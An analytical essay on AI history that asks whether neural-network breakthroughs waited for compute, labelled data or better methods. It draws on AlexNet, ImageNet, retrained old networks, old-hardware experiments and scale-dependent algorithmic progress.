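Older networks passed each unit's sum through a curve such as tanh, which goes flat for large inputs. Where the curve is flat, changing the weights hardly affects the output, so the error signal is close to zero and learning stalls. A ReLU outputs max(0, x), which is zero for negative inputs and x itself for positive ones, so it never flattens out for positive inputs. In a test on small images, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with tanh. Krizhevsky and colleagues say they could not have experimented with networks as large as theirs without ReLUs.

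A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an old method's performance. ReLU's gain in this test was about 6, while the GPU in the MNIST experiment gave a speedup of 40. If, very roughly, both numbers also hold for AlexNet, training would have taken 33 days with tanh instead of ReLU, 220 days without GPUs, and over three and a half years with tanh and no GPUs. By this estimate hardware contributed more than ReLU, but a year of repeated experiments would have required both.

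Training also used dropout. At each step, the program set each unit's output in two of the layers to zero with a probability of one half, so no unit could rely on particular others being present. Without dropout the network overfitted badly, meaning that it learned accidents of the training images that did not carry over to new ones. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, so in effect it used spare compute to make up for a shortage of data.

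Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised the project, has listed what had been wrong with neural networks before. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo summarise his list in four points: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers initialised the weights in a stupid way, and they used the wrong type of non-linearity (tanh and similar curves instead of ReLU). The first two points support the claim that neural networks waited for data and computing power, and the last two support the rival claim that they needed better methods.

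Hinton's explanation of why neural networks took so long to work has changed over the years. In his abstract for a talk on pretraining, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, he blames scarce labels and the difficulty of finding good weights, and doesn't mention slow computers. In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, he said that computers had been thousands of times too slow, datasets hundreds of times too small, and the initial weights usually too small. In a prologue to the reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) mention only data and computation, and say that researchers had been wrong to think that learning from random initial weights was too difficult. These explanations are an expert's judgement after the fact, and nobody measured how far short the computers and datasets fell.

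Initialisation matters because weights that start too small shrink the error signal at every layer. Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, a commentary on early remarks by Sutskever, argues that poor initialisation limits a network's final performance even when the data and hardware are perfect. More compute would not help in that case, which counts against the view that hardware explains everything.

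The best evidence against this is the MNIST experiment, in which Cireşan's networks matched the best published results with tanh, no dropout, and initial weights drawn at random from a fixed range. So the new techniques weren't needed for digits. They may have been needed for ImageNet, where the network had five times as many parameters and the images were much more varied, but the AlexNet paper does not report a full-size run without ReLU or with a different initialisation.

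ReLU looks more like an idea that people neglected than one that had to wait for faster hardware or more data. Schmidhuber points out that Fukushima introduced it in 1969, and that Stephen Hanson published a method related to dropout in 1990. The test in which ReLU was six times faster used a small network and small images, so its advantage did not depend on the hardware of 2012. Andrej Karpathy later retrained LeCun's 1989 network with modern techniques to see what they would have added.

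Techniques kept mattering after AlexNet. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) studied more than a hundred computer vision models and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, ten years of better algorithms are equivalent to about 10,000 times as much compute. But this rate describes how quickly a method improves once it works, and a method can improve quickly even if it first had to wait a long time for hardware.

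### ImageNet as a separate trigger

In 2006, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist now at Stanford, began planning ImageNet, a dataset with pictures for every English noun. Her group took the categories from WordNet, a database of words and the relations between them. They collected candidate pictures from the web and paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label them. According to Understanding AI, most of Li's colleagues thought the dataset was ludicrously large. By 2009 it was several orders of magnitude bigger than any earlier image dataset, and from 2010 Li ran a yearly contest using part of it.

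A large dataset by itself did not do much for the older methods. The best entry in the 2010 ImageNet contest had an error rate of 28.2%. Over the next two years, the best published error rate on the same images fell only to 25.7%, with a method built on hand-designed SIFT features. AlexNet then reduced it to 17.0%.

GPUs also had limited effect without a large labelled dataset. In the abstract of another talk, *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, Hinton describes networks from his group that learned about 100 million parameters, more than AlexNet had, in a few GPU days. They trained on far fewer than a million labelled images, and although their results were as good as anyone's, they did not persuade the field to switch to neural networks. The comparison with AlexNet isn't clean, because these networks also had a different design, but it suggests that labelled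 images were by then scarcer than GPUs.

Labels were a bottleneck because each one supplies little information. Picking one category out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits to set 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky and colleagues compensated by cutting slightly smaller pictures out of each image at random positions and mirroring them, which gave 2,048 versions of every image. Without that, they write, overfitting would have forced them to use much smaller networks. The shortage would have been many times worse with most earlier collections, which had only tens of thousands of labelled images.

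The idea that data matters more than clever methods was already popular at Google. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. Their main examples of success were speech recognition and translation, where people already produce transcripts and translations for their own purposes. Hardly anyone needs to sort photographs by noun, so Li had to pay for it. ImageNet's arrival therefore depended much more on one person's decision than the arrival of faster chips did.

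Data can also matter when compute doesn't. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore* reports a talk by the computer vision researcher Alexei Efros about face detection around 2001. Three algorithms did about equally well using little processing power. Efros thinks the real advance came when researchers saw that the training data also needed plenty of pictures without faces.

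### Do datasets set the date?

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and entrepreneur, tried to put numbers on this in 2016. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, he took six well-known advances in AI and compared the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset:

| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
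| Google translation from Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson at the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, on ImageNet, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind on 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

The averages are 18.2 and 2.7 years, which match the essay's figures of about 18 and less than 3. Wissner-Gross concluded that datasets might have been the limiting factor, and that the algorithms for many breakthroughs may already exist in old papers.

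Like Sutton's four cases, the sample contains only successes. A fair test would list all the large datasets of the period and count how many were followed by a breakthrough within three years. Hinton's group, for instance, also used a collection of 80 million small pictures from the web, but no comparable breakthrough followed.

A worse problem is that the essay dates algorithms by their oldest recognisable ancestor but datasets by their most recent version. It counts Watson's documents as one year old because someone had updated them the year before, though Wikipedia, one of the sources, dates from 2001. If the essay dated algorithms by their most recent version, they would be new too, since each system used a new variant of the old method. GoogLeNet's design, for example, dates from 2014.

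Even with consistent dating, a short delay would be weak evidence. Suppose a field gets a new standard dataset every five years, and researchers always use the newest one. The dataset used in a breakthrough will then be 2.5 years old on average, even if datasets have no effect on when breakthroughs happen. The average in the Edge essay, 2.7 years, is close to that.

The essay leaves out hardware, which would pass the same test. IBM built Deep Blue's chess chips for that machine, and the graphics cards used to train AlexNet were about two years old when it won. Deep Blue is also a strange example, because it won mainly by search, and its collection of 700,000 grandmaster games was a supplement. The Atari "dataset" is a set of games that a program can play for as long as it has compute.

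So the comparison does not show that datasets determine when ideas start to work. The history of ImageNet supports a narrower claim much better: neural networks had lacked at least two things for recognising objects in photographs, and one of them, a large labelled dataset, arrived separately from the other.

Jack Morris, an AI researcher, updated the argument in 2025 in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He argues that four breakthroughs each let models learn from a new source of data. For AlexNet the source was ImageNet, and for transformers it was the text of the web. Training on human feedback used people's judgements about which answers they prefer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, learned from "verifiers", programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer automatically. Morris thinks the methods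 behind all four existed by the 1990s, and that without the transformer some other design would have learned from the same text.

The evidence for that last point is a project in which researchers spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a different type of network, in hundreds of ways. It eventually did about as well as a transformer on the same data. Morris infers that a dataset limits what any model can learn from it. That may be true, but one tie after a year of tuning is weak evidence, and two designs can reach the same result with very different amounts of compute.

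Timing is a bigger problem for the argument. The dataset behind Google's 2005 translation system had more than 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, six times as many as GPT-3 trained on 15 years later. Google, at least, had plenty of text in 2005, but nobody had a network design and enough compute to make full use of it. Compilers, which can check code automatically, date from the 1950s, but an automatic checker only helps once a model gets some answers right. If a model solves one problem in ten, ten attempts yield about one success to learn from, but if it solves one in a million, nearly all the compute goes on failures. In both cases the data source was old and models became good enough to use it, which is closer to the original claim about waiting than to the claim that datasets determined the timing.

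Morris expects the next breakthrough to come from a new source of data, perhaps video or robots, and points out that Google owns YouTube. Any group could enter the 2012 ImageNet contest and use its dataset, so no group had better data than the others. A developer that owns its data could keep rivals from catching up even if they had just as many chips.

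## Would today's methods have worked on the computers of the 1980s and 1990s?

Hardware and know-how improved at the same time, so the history of neural networks alone isn't enough to tell which was missing. Estimating how a modern method would have done on an old machine separates the two. People lacked the knowledge if the method would have run well, and the compute if it would have taken decades. A reasonable standard for running well is that training finishes within a few months and the result beats the best methods of the time.

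### A 1989 network with modern techniques

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, tried this with the network that LeCun's team trained in 1989 to read digits. The network had only 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels. The original training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network got 102 of 2,007 test images wrong. The original images are probably lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST to the same size. His copy trained in 90 seconds on a laptop and made 82 errors. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"*, a set of exercises for students, follows Karpathy's steps.

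Karpathy then added modern techniques one after another, keeping each change:

| Change | Passes through the data | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 82 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW optimiser | 23 | 72 |
| Randomly shifted images | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLU | 80 | 32 |

With cross-entropy, which penalises the network for giving the correct digit a low probability, the network overfitted. It made no errors on the training images but did no better on new ones. AdamW, which gives each weight its own step size, helped a little. Most of the gain came from dropout and from moving each image by up to a pixel, which both reduce overfitting. ReLU made no substantial difference when Karpathy tried it alone on the original network, so the sixfold speedup the AlexNet paper reports probably depends on the network's size or design.

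The techniques removed about 60% of the errors, and all of them would have run on the workstation, though the extra passes would have lengthened training from three days to almost 12. By the standard above, LeCun's team lacked knowledge.

More data also helped, but less than the new techniques did. With 50,000 training images and none of the new techniques, the network made 54 errors. With both, it made 24, though the difference between that and the 32 errors with the techniques alone could partly be chance. Karpathy notes that more data would have slowed training but not the finished network. His run made 100 passes through the 50,000 images, 30 times as many image presentations as in 1989, and would have taken about three months on the workstation.

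After that, Karpathy ran out of improvements. A tiny transformer for images did worse than the convolutional network, and he pointed out that several other modern inventions only matter in much larger networks. He concluded that further gains in 1989 would have needed a bigger computer.

### Ten years for one network

By contrast, the plain network that set the 2010 MNIST record would have been impractical to train in the late 1990s. Training would have taken 190 days on an ordinary 2010 processor and about ten years on one from the late 1990s. These figures are slightly too high because they assume that the graphics card sped up everything 40-fold, whereas Cireşan and colleagues report only a tenfold speedup for deforming the images. That step took 93 seconds per pass on an ordinary processor, so it took about 9 seconds on the card, where a whole pass took roughly four to six minutes. Correcting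 for this takes only about five days off the 190.

The calculation also assumes that the processor ran an efficient program. Cireşan and colleagues say that instructions that handle several numbers at once could make a processor at most four times faster. If their comparison left these out, the ten years could fall to two and a half, which is still far too long.

The last assumption is that the work stays on one processor. The program updates the weights after every image, and each update depends on the one before, so the work would not have split perfectly across many processors. If it had, the fastest supercomputer of 2001 could have done the run's roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP in under half an hour. A group with ordinary computers lacked compute, and even one with a supercomputer would have needed a different training procedure.

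### New software on old machines

Researchers in other fields have run the same test with programs that don't need training. A hardware overhang exists when the hardware is good enough for some result but the software is not. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how Stockfish 8, a leading chess program, would have played on the machines of the 1990s. Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish could examine, matching each limit to the speed of chips from different years, and had it play 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and older programs.

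Stockfish reached Garry Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second. An Intel 486 chip from 1994 could run 70 million. So a desktop computer running Stockfish could have played at the world champion's level three years before Deep Blue. It would have examined at most a few thousand positions per second, compared with 200 million for Deep Blue and its 480 special chess chips.

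Hippke simulated the old machines rather than using real ones, and gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which hardly any 486 had. But memory seems to matter little for Stockfish's strength. Hippke estimates the error in the compute figures at less than 50%, which is small compared with a gap of two to three orders of magnitude. The gap shrinks on the even slower 386 machines, where no program can do much.

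The same experiment shows how the test can mislead. Leela Chess Zero, a neural network program, reaches a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, a chip of the mid-1990s. But creating such a network takes orders of magnitude more compute than running it, so nobody could have made the program on that machine.

Hippke's follow-up, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, covers 2013 to 2021. The 2013 version of Stockfish needed about 32 times more compute to match the 2021 version, while good desktop processors became about eight times faster. Software therefore contributed about five doublings and hardware about three. Hippke credits algorithms with 50–70% of the improvement, an estimate based only on very fast games.

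*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) puts more weight on hardware. It finds that computing power explains 49–94% of the improvement in five fields: chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. But hardware and software improved together, so some of the improvement statistically attributed to hardware may have come from software.

An experiment with real old hardware suggests that such shares have no single right value. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, took programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. They ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on a 1999 Pentium III and on a 2019 machine, with 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The best solver in each group solved this many:

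| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 73 | 93 |
| New solvers | 106 | 195 |

New hardware alone increased the number of problems solved by 20, new software alone by 33, and both together by 122. Most of the progress needed both, so dividing it between them is arbitrary. The solver that did best on the 2019 machine solved 195 problems there but 77 on the old one, four more than a solver from 1996. Fichte and colleagues warn that other problems might give different results, since they had to choose ones that were not too hard for the old solvers or too easy for the new ones.

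### AlexNet without graphics cards

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown retrained later image-recognition network designs on ImageNet and counted the FLOP each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient design, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as many operations per pass.

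The factor of 44 is approximate. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have made the factor 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the size of the updates shrank during training, which often made the later networks two to four times more efficient. On the other hand, they did little to tune the later designs for this level of accuracy. They also think the figure leaves out the largest gains, because AlexNet itself probably did far better than earlier methods would have with the same compute.

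Training AlexNet without graphics cards would have taken very roughly 220 days on an ordinary processor of about 2010. A design that needs 44 times less computation would have taken five days on that processor, and 100 days on one from the late 1990s. If the saving were only 30-fold, the older processor would have needed about 150 days. These estimates assume that both designs suit an ordinary processor equally well. If they are even roughly right, one person with a PC, the right design and the data could have matched AlexNet more than ten years earlier.

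But nobody had 1.2 million labelled photographs in the late 1990s, and storing that many uncompressed at AlexNet's resolution takes about 236 gigabytes, far more than a PC's disk held at the time.

### GPT-2 on the fastest computer of 2001

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a harder case. Karpathy now runs nanochat, a project for training small language models cheaply. Its *Leaderboard* lists the fastest runs that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. A run in January 2026 did it in 3.04 hours on eight NVIDIA H100 chips and used 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. By March the record was 1.80 hours, but the leaderboard gives no FLOP total for the later runs.

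The fastest computer from November 2000 to November 2001 was ASCI White, which filled more than two hundred cabinets at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2000 to November 2001*, it reached 7.2 × 10¹² operations per second on a standard test by June 2001. At that speed, the January run would have taken

4.33 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (7.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 million seconds, or about 70 days.

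Even at ASCI White's theoretical peak, which TOP500 lists as 12.3 × 10¹² operations per second, the training run would have taken 41 days. At the machine's speed on the standard test, it would have taken about 70 days, and probably longer in practice, because the test is a large matrix calculation that supercomputers do unusually well. The machine's six terabytes of memory would have been enough, since training a model of GPT-2's size takes a few tens of gigabytes plus working space.

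So a GPT-2-level model passes the test, but only with exclusive use of the world's best computer for more than two months. The original 2019 training method would not have passed. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week. If they ran at a third of their top speed, the run used about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would have taken more than three years on ASCI White. By this rough estimate, better methods cut the compute 18-fold over seven years. METR (2026) cites two estimates, for a smaller version of GPT-2, of a 1.6- to 1.7-fold gain per year, which would be 27- to 41-fold over seven years.

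The total cost fell much further, from about $43,000 to $73, a 600-fold drop according to Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2026). If better methods account for a factor of 18 to 41, cheaper computation accounts for the remaining factor of 15 to 33. That part of the saving, which includes software that makes fuller use of the chips, would not have helped anyone in 2001.

The training text is also an obstacle. The January run used nearly nine billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Its makers selected the pages with a classifier trained on a large language model's ratings, so the data was partly a product of later and much bigger computers. The choice of text matters a lot. In March, nanochat's training time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, mainly because it switched to a different collection.

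### The cost of finding the method

Each of these tests gives the old machine a finished method and leaves out the work of finding it. Karpathy already knew which proposals from the previous 33 years had worked well. If LeCun's team had needed 50 full-length trials to find the same changes, at 12 days each, the trials would have occupied the workstation for more than a year and a half. Karpathy's laptop could run them in about five hours.

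The same goes for chess. Stockfish's developers test new versions by having them play old ones. A 486 is about 1,400 times slower than a 2019 processor, so a day of test games would have taken nearly four years. Part of EfficientNet's efficiency comes from a computer search through many designs, but Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run, not the search. Searches can take a lot of computing even when the gains are tiny. AI agents at Prime Intellect used about 14,000 chip-hours to cut the number of steps in one training record by 2%.

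An old machine that could run a method may therefore have been much too slow for researchers to discover the method with it. This weakens the argument that knowledge was what was missing, especially in chess, where progress came from thousands of small, tested changes. It matters less for shifting images or dropout, which a person can think of without a computer and try in a few runs.

### Which ideas lacked compute, and which lacked knowledge?

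Cross-entropy, shifted images and dropout were held back mainly because too few people knew about them. Large plain networks needed more compute than groups without a supercomputer had. Recognising objects in photographs depended more on a better design and labelled pictures than on graphics cards, although the cards made it much easier to find a design that worked. GPT-2-level language models lacked the necessary design, data and compute. The transformer came only in 2017, and just a handful of machines in the world could have trained a model of that level in 2001.

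The claim that ideas waited for compute is incomplete, because the compute an idea needs to work falls as people learn to use it better. Hardware sets the earliest date an idea can work only for a given state of knowledge. The AlexNet and GPT-2 figures suggest that such learning can substitute for ten years or more of improvement in chips.

Today's methods for training language models would have brought only a small part of their present benefit on a small computer of the 1990s. One estimate puts the total efficiency gain from better training methods between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations at small scale, estimated the effect of the others from published work, and could account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

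## Why do some ideas pay off only in large models?

Estimates of a 22,000-fold efficiency gain and a gain of less than 100-fold could both be right, because the larger comes from big models and the smaller from experiments on small ones. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a few methods reduce compute by a larger factor as developers use more of it. They therefore treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C) instead of a single number, such as the 6 for ReLU. If the old method reaches some error with compute C, the new method reaches the same error with C/f(C). A method that halves the compute needed at every scale has f(C) = 2, while f(C) rises with C for a scale-dependent method.

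### How a better method can look worse

Suppose the old method's error, not counting the floor that no compute gets below, is a × C^(−α). The new method's error is b × C^(−β), with β greater than α, so it falls faster. To find f, set the old method's error at C equal to the new method's error at C/f:

a × C^(−α) = b × (C/f)^(−β)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

Since α/β is less than 1, f keeps rising with C. The methods tie where f = 1, which happens at

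C* = (b/a)^(1/(β − α))

With the made-up values a = 10, b = 100, α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the tie is at 10²⁰ FLOP:

| Compute (FLOP) | Old method's error | New method's error | f(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.26 | 1.58 | 0.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10²² | 0.79 | 0.63 | 10 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.63 | 0.40 | 100 |

On a graph of error against compute with logarithmic axes, both methods are straight lines. The new method's line starts higher, falls more steeply and crosses the other at 10²⁰ FLOP. A careful researcher who tunes both methods fairly at 10¹⁸ FLOP will see 26% more error from the new one, which would need ten times the compute to match the old method's result, so rejecting it is the correct decision at that budget.

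Between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, the old method's error falls by 21% and the new method's by 37%, so a researcher who tested both at several sizes could extend the lines and predict the crossing. But this works only if the lines stay straight.

### Which changes depended on scale?

Gundlach and colleagues began with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part at a time with an alternative, mostly an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. The biggest reduction in compute, a factor of 1.87, came from moving normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range) earlier in each layer. The AdamW optimiser reduced compute by a factor of 1.67 compared with plain gradient descent, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. The schedule for shrinking the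 updates made less than 5% difference.

Testing these changes one at a time exaggerates how much compute they save. Undoing four of them together raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.33, although the separate estimates multiply to 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit.

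They then compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory instead of using attention. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs on web text, at sizes from 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. GPT-3 has about 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these.

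The transformer's error fell faster with compute (an exponent of 0.093) than the LSTM's (0.067). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an error of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. If the trend holds, the gap was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. A transformer without four of the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements hardly changed the exponent.

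With fitted coefficients of 39.7 for the LSTM and 86.2 for the transformer, the two designs tie at a C* of about 9 × 10¹² FLOP, which a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second completes in about a hundredth of a second. The fit covers only runs above 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the exact figure means little, but the transformer was well ahead at every size in that range. Its advantage depends on scale, but researchers did not have to wait for more compute to benefit from it, which fits what Sastry and colleagues noted about its invention.

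The other change that depends on scale is how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that favoured bigger models. With 100 times more compute, developers following it would use about 29 times more parameters but only 3.5 times more tokens. In 2022, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that both should grow equally, by 10 times each in this example. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's experiments. The error did little harm at that size, but it did more as developers applied the rule to larger models.

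Gundlach and colleagues estimate that replacing the LSTM gave a 352-fold gain for a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about as much as a notable model used in 2023. The better division of compute multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else they count multiplies it by about 2.6. The total is 3,360-fold, which is 6.5 times short of 22,000. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where a 100-fold gain counts as two 10-fold gains. The other changes they tested gave about the same gain at every scale, and less than 10-fold in total.

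### Is it progress or just more compute?

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured rate of algorithmic progress comes from growing compute budgets. Published estimates usually give this progress as a rate per year, as if useful discoveries arrived steadily. But the compute behind notable models has risen about 4.1-fold a year. If the gain from a discovery grows with compute, an old discovery appears more valuable each year even if nobody discovers anything new.

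Their example is a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parameters on each token. As compute grows, these models become about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, which amounts to no progress over that baseline. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little without the older method it is measured against.

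Developers with more compute can also gain more from the same published idea. With the fitted exponents, f(C) for the transformer grows roughly as C^0.28, so a developer with a thousand times more compute gains about seven times as much from switching to it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over the same period. This supports the claim that compute determines leads, because a small developer can know everything a large one knows and still gain less from it.

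### How solid are these numbers?

The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, using roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP. The fitted curve implies that an LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the lower of the two error levels, so even the figure of 29 relies on extrapolation. The figure of 352 relies on extrapolating by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises an earlier version of the study for relying on extrapolation, and adds that the scale dependence might itself change with scale.

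Small errors in the exponents matter a lot over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they kept the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they kept the coefficients fixed instead.

The LSTM may also have been weaker than it could have been. It had a single layer, although Gundlach and colleagues found that two layers did worse at the sizes they tested. They acknowledge that more tuning at every size might improve how LSTMs scale, and that researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well. Nobody has put comparable effort into large LSTMs.

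The study also leaves out experiments on training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes had cut it 3.7-fold. The modest gain from recipes fits what Gundlach and colleagues found, because the comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. But Gundlach and colleagues' 88% is a share of the gains they could reconstruct, and including a 12-fold gain from data would lower it.

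Better data quality may instead help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can absorb nearly anything. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes a study in which filtering the data helped at small compute budgets but hurt at large enough ones. A developer who tests only small models can therefore adopt ideas that will not help a large one and reject ideas that would.

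Forethought also cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. Their estimates of its size differ, with one reporting a 7-fold advantage at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold advantage at only 10²⁰ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant factor of 2, which would understate the role of scale. There is good evidence that some gains grow with compute, but estimates of the total gain at the frontier are little more than guesses.

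### Two methods that failed in small models

The transformer was already ahead in small experiments. Two later methods come closer to the made-up example, because they made small models worse.

Instruction tuning means further training an already trained language model on many tasks phrased as instructions, such as "translate this sentence into Chinese", in the hope that it will then follow instructions for other tasks. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested this at Google in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They grouped 62 datasets into 12 types of task, left whole types out of training, and tested the model on those types without giving it any worked examples.

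"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested instruction tuning on models of five sizes. It improved performance on tasks not seen in training at 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but made it worse at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. The paper suggests that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may have used up the small models' entire capacity, while the large models had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. The paper tested no size between 8 billion and 68 billion, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range.

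Step-by-step prompting needs no extra training. The user puts a few solved problems into the prompt with the working written out, and the model imitates the format. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used eight such examples. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, several of their models solved these shares:

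| Model | Parameters (billions) | Answer only | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often never reached a usable answer. Wei and his co-authors concluded that the method helps only at around 100 billion parameters. But size alone did not set the threshold even in 2022, since in their own results the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled while that of the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA barely rose.

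A simple calculation shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose a problem takes four steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, so it gets the whole solution right with probability p⁴. If it can guess the answer 5% of the time without working, writing out the steps helps only when p is above 47%. At p = 90%, it solves 66% of the problems this way. Writing out the steps can therefore go from harmful to very useful even when the model's skill at single steps improves gradually.

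### How the thresholds moved

Smaller models soon became better at following instructions. In *Go-tuning* (2022), an extra stage of training let smaller models outperform OPT-175B, which is about the size of GPT-3, on average across unseen tasks. Large models still had a big lead on some complicated tasks. *Small Language Models are Good Too* (2024) tested instruction-tuned models of up to 70 billion parameters on sorting texts into categories they had not trained on. On many datasets, the small models did about as well as the large ones.

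The threshold has not disappeared, however. *CLASS-IT* (2025) reports on instruction tuning for very small models trained on limited text. The tuning helped somewhat when the models were then trained further on a specific task, but it brought no comparable improvement on tests without that extra training.

Smaller models can now work step by step too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does so with about 21 billion parameters, an eighth as many as GPT-3. According to Epoch AI, it used the same training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects. It could be smaller partly because it trained on far more text, so a method that works with fewer parameters does not necessarily need less compute. But the better score for the same compute must come from better data and methods.

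Distillation lowers the compute as well. DistilBERT, Epoch AI's example, kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. Because the stronger model comes first, small models can gain an ability that nobody could have discovered by training small models alone.

The thresholds may depend on how much a model has learned rather than on how big it is. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues repeatedly tested models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters during training. On several tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, performance stayed near chance until the model's error at predicting text fell below a value that was about the same for all three sizes. A small model could then cross the same threshold by training for long enough or on better text. This would fit the claim in *Most Algorithmic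 Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning started to work once language models were good enough to earn some reward.

But a model's prediction error doesn't fully show what it can do. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes two models that predicted text equally well but differed greatly in their abilities.

### Are sudden abilities an illusion?

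Step-by-step prompting is one of many examples of what *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls emergent abilities. The paper defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extending the results of small models. In one example from the survey by Berti and colleagues, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

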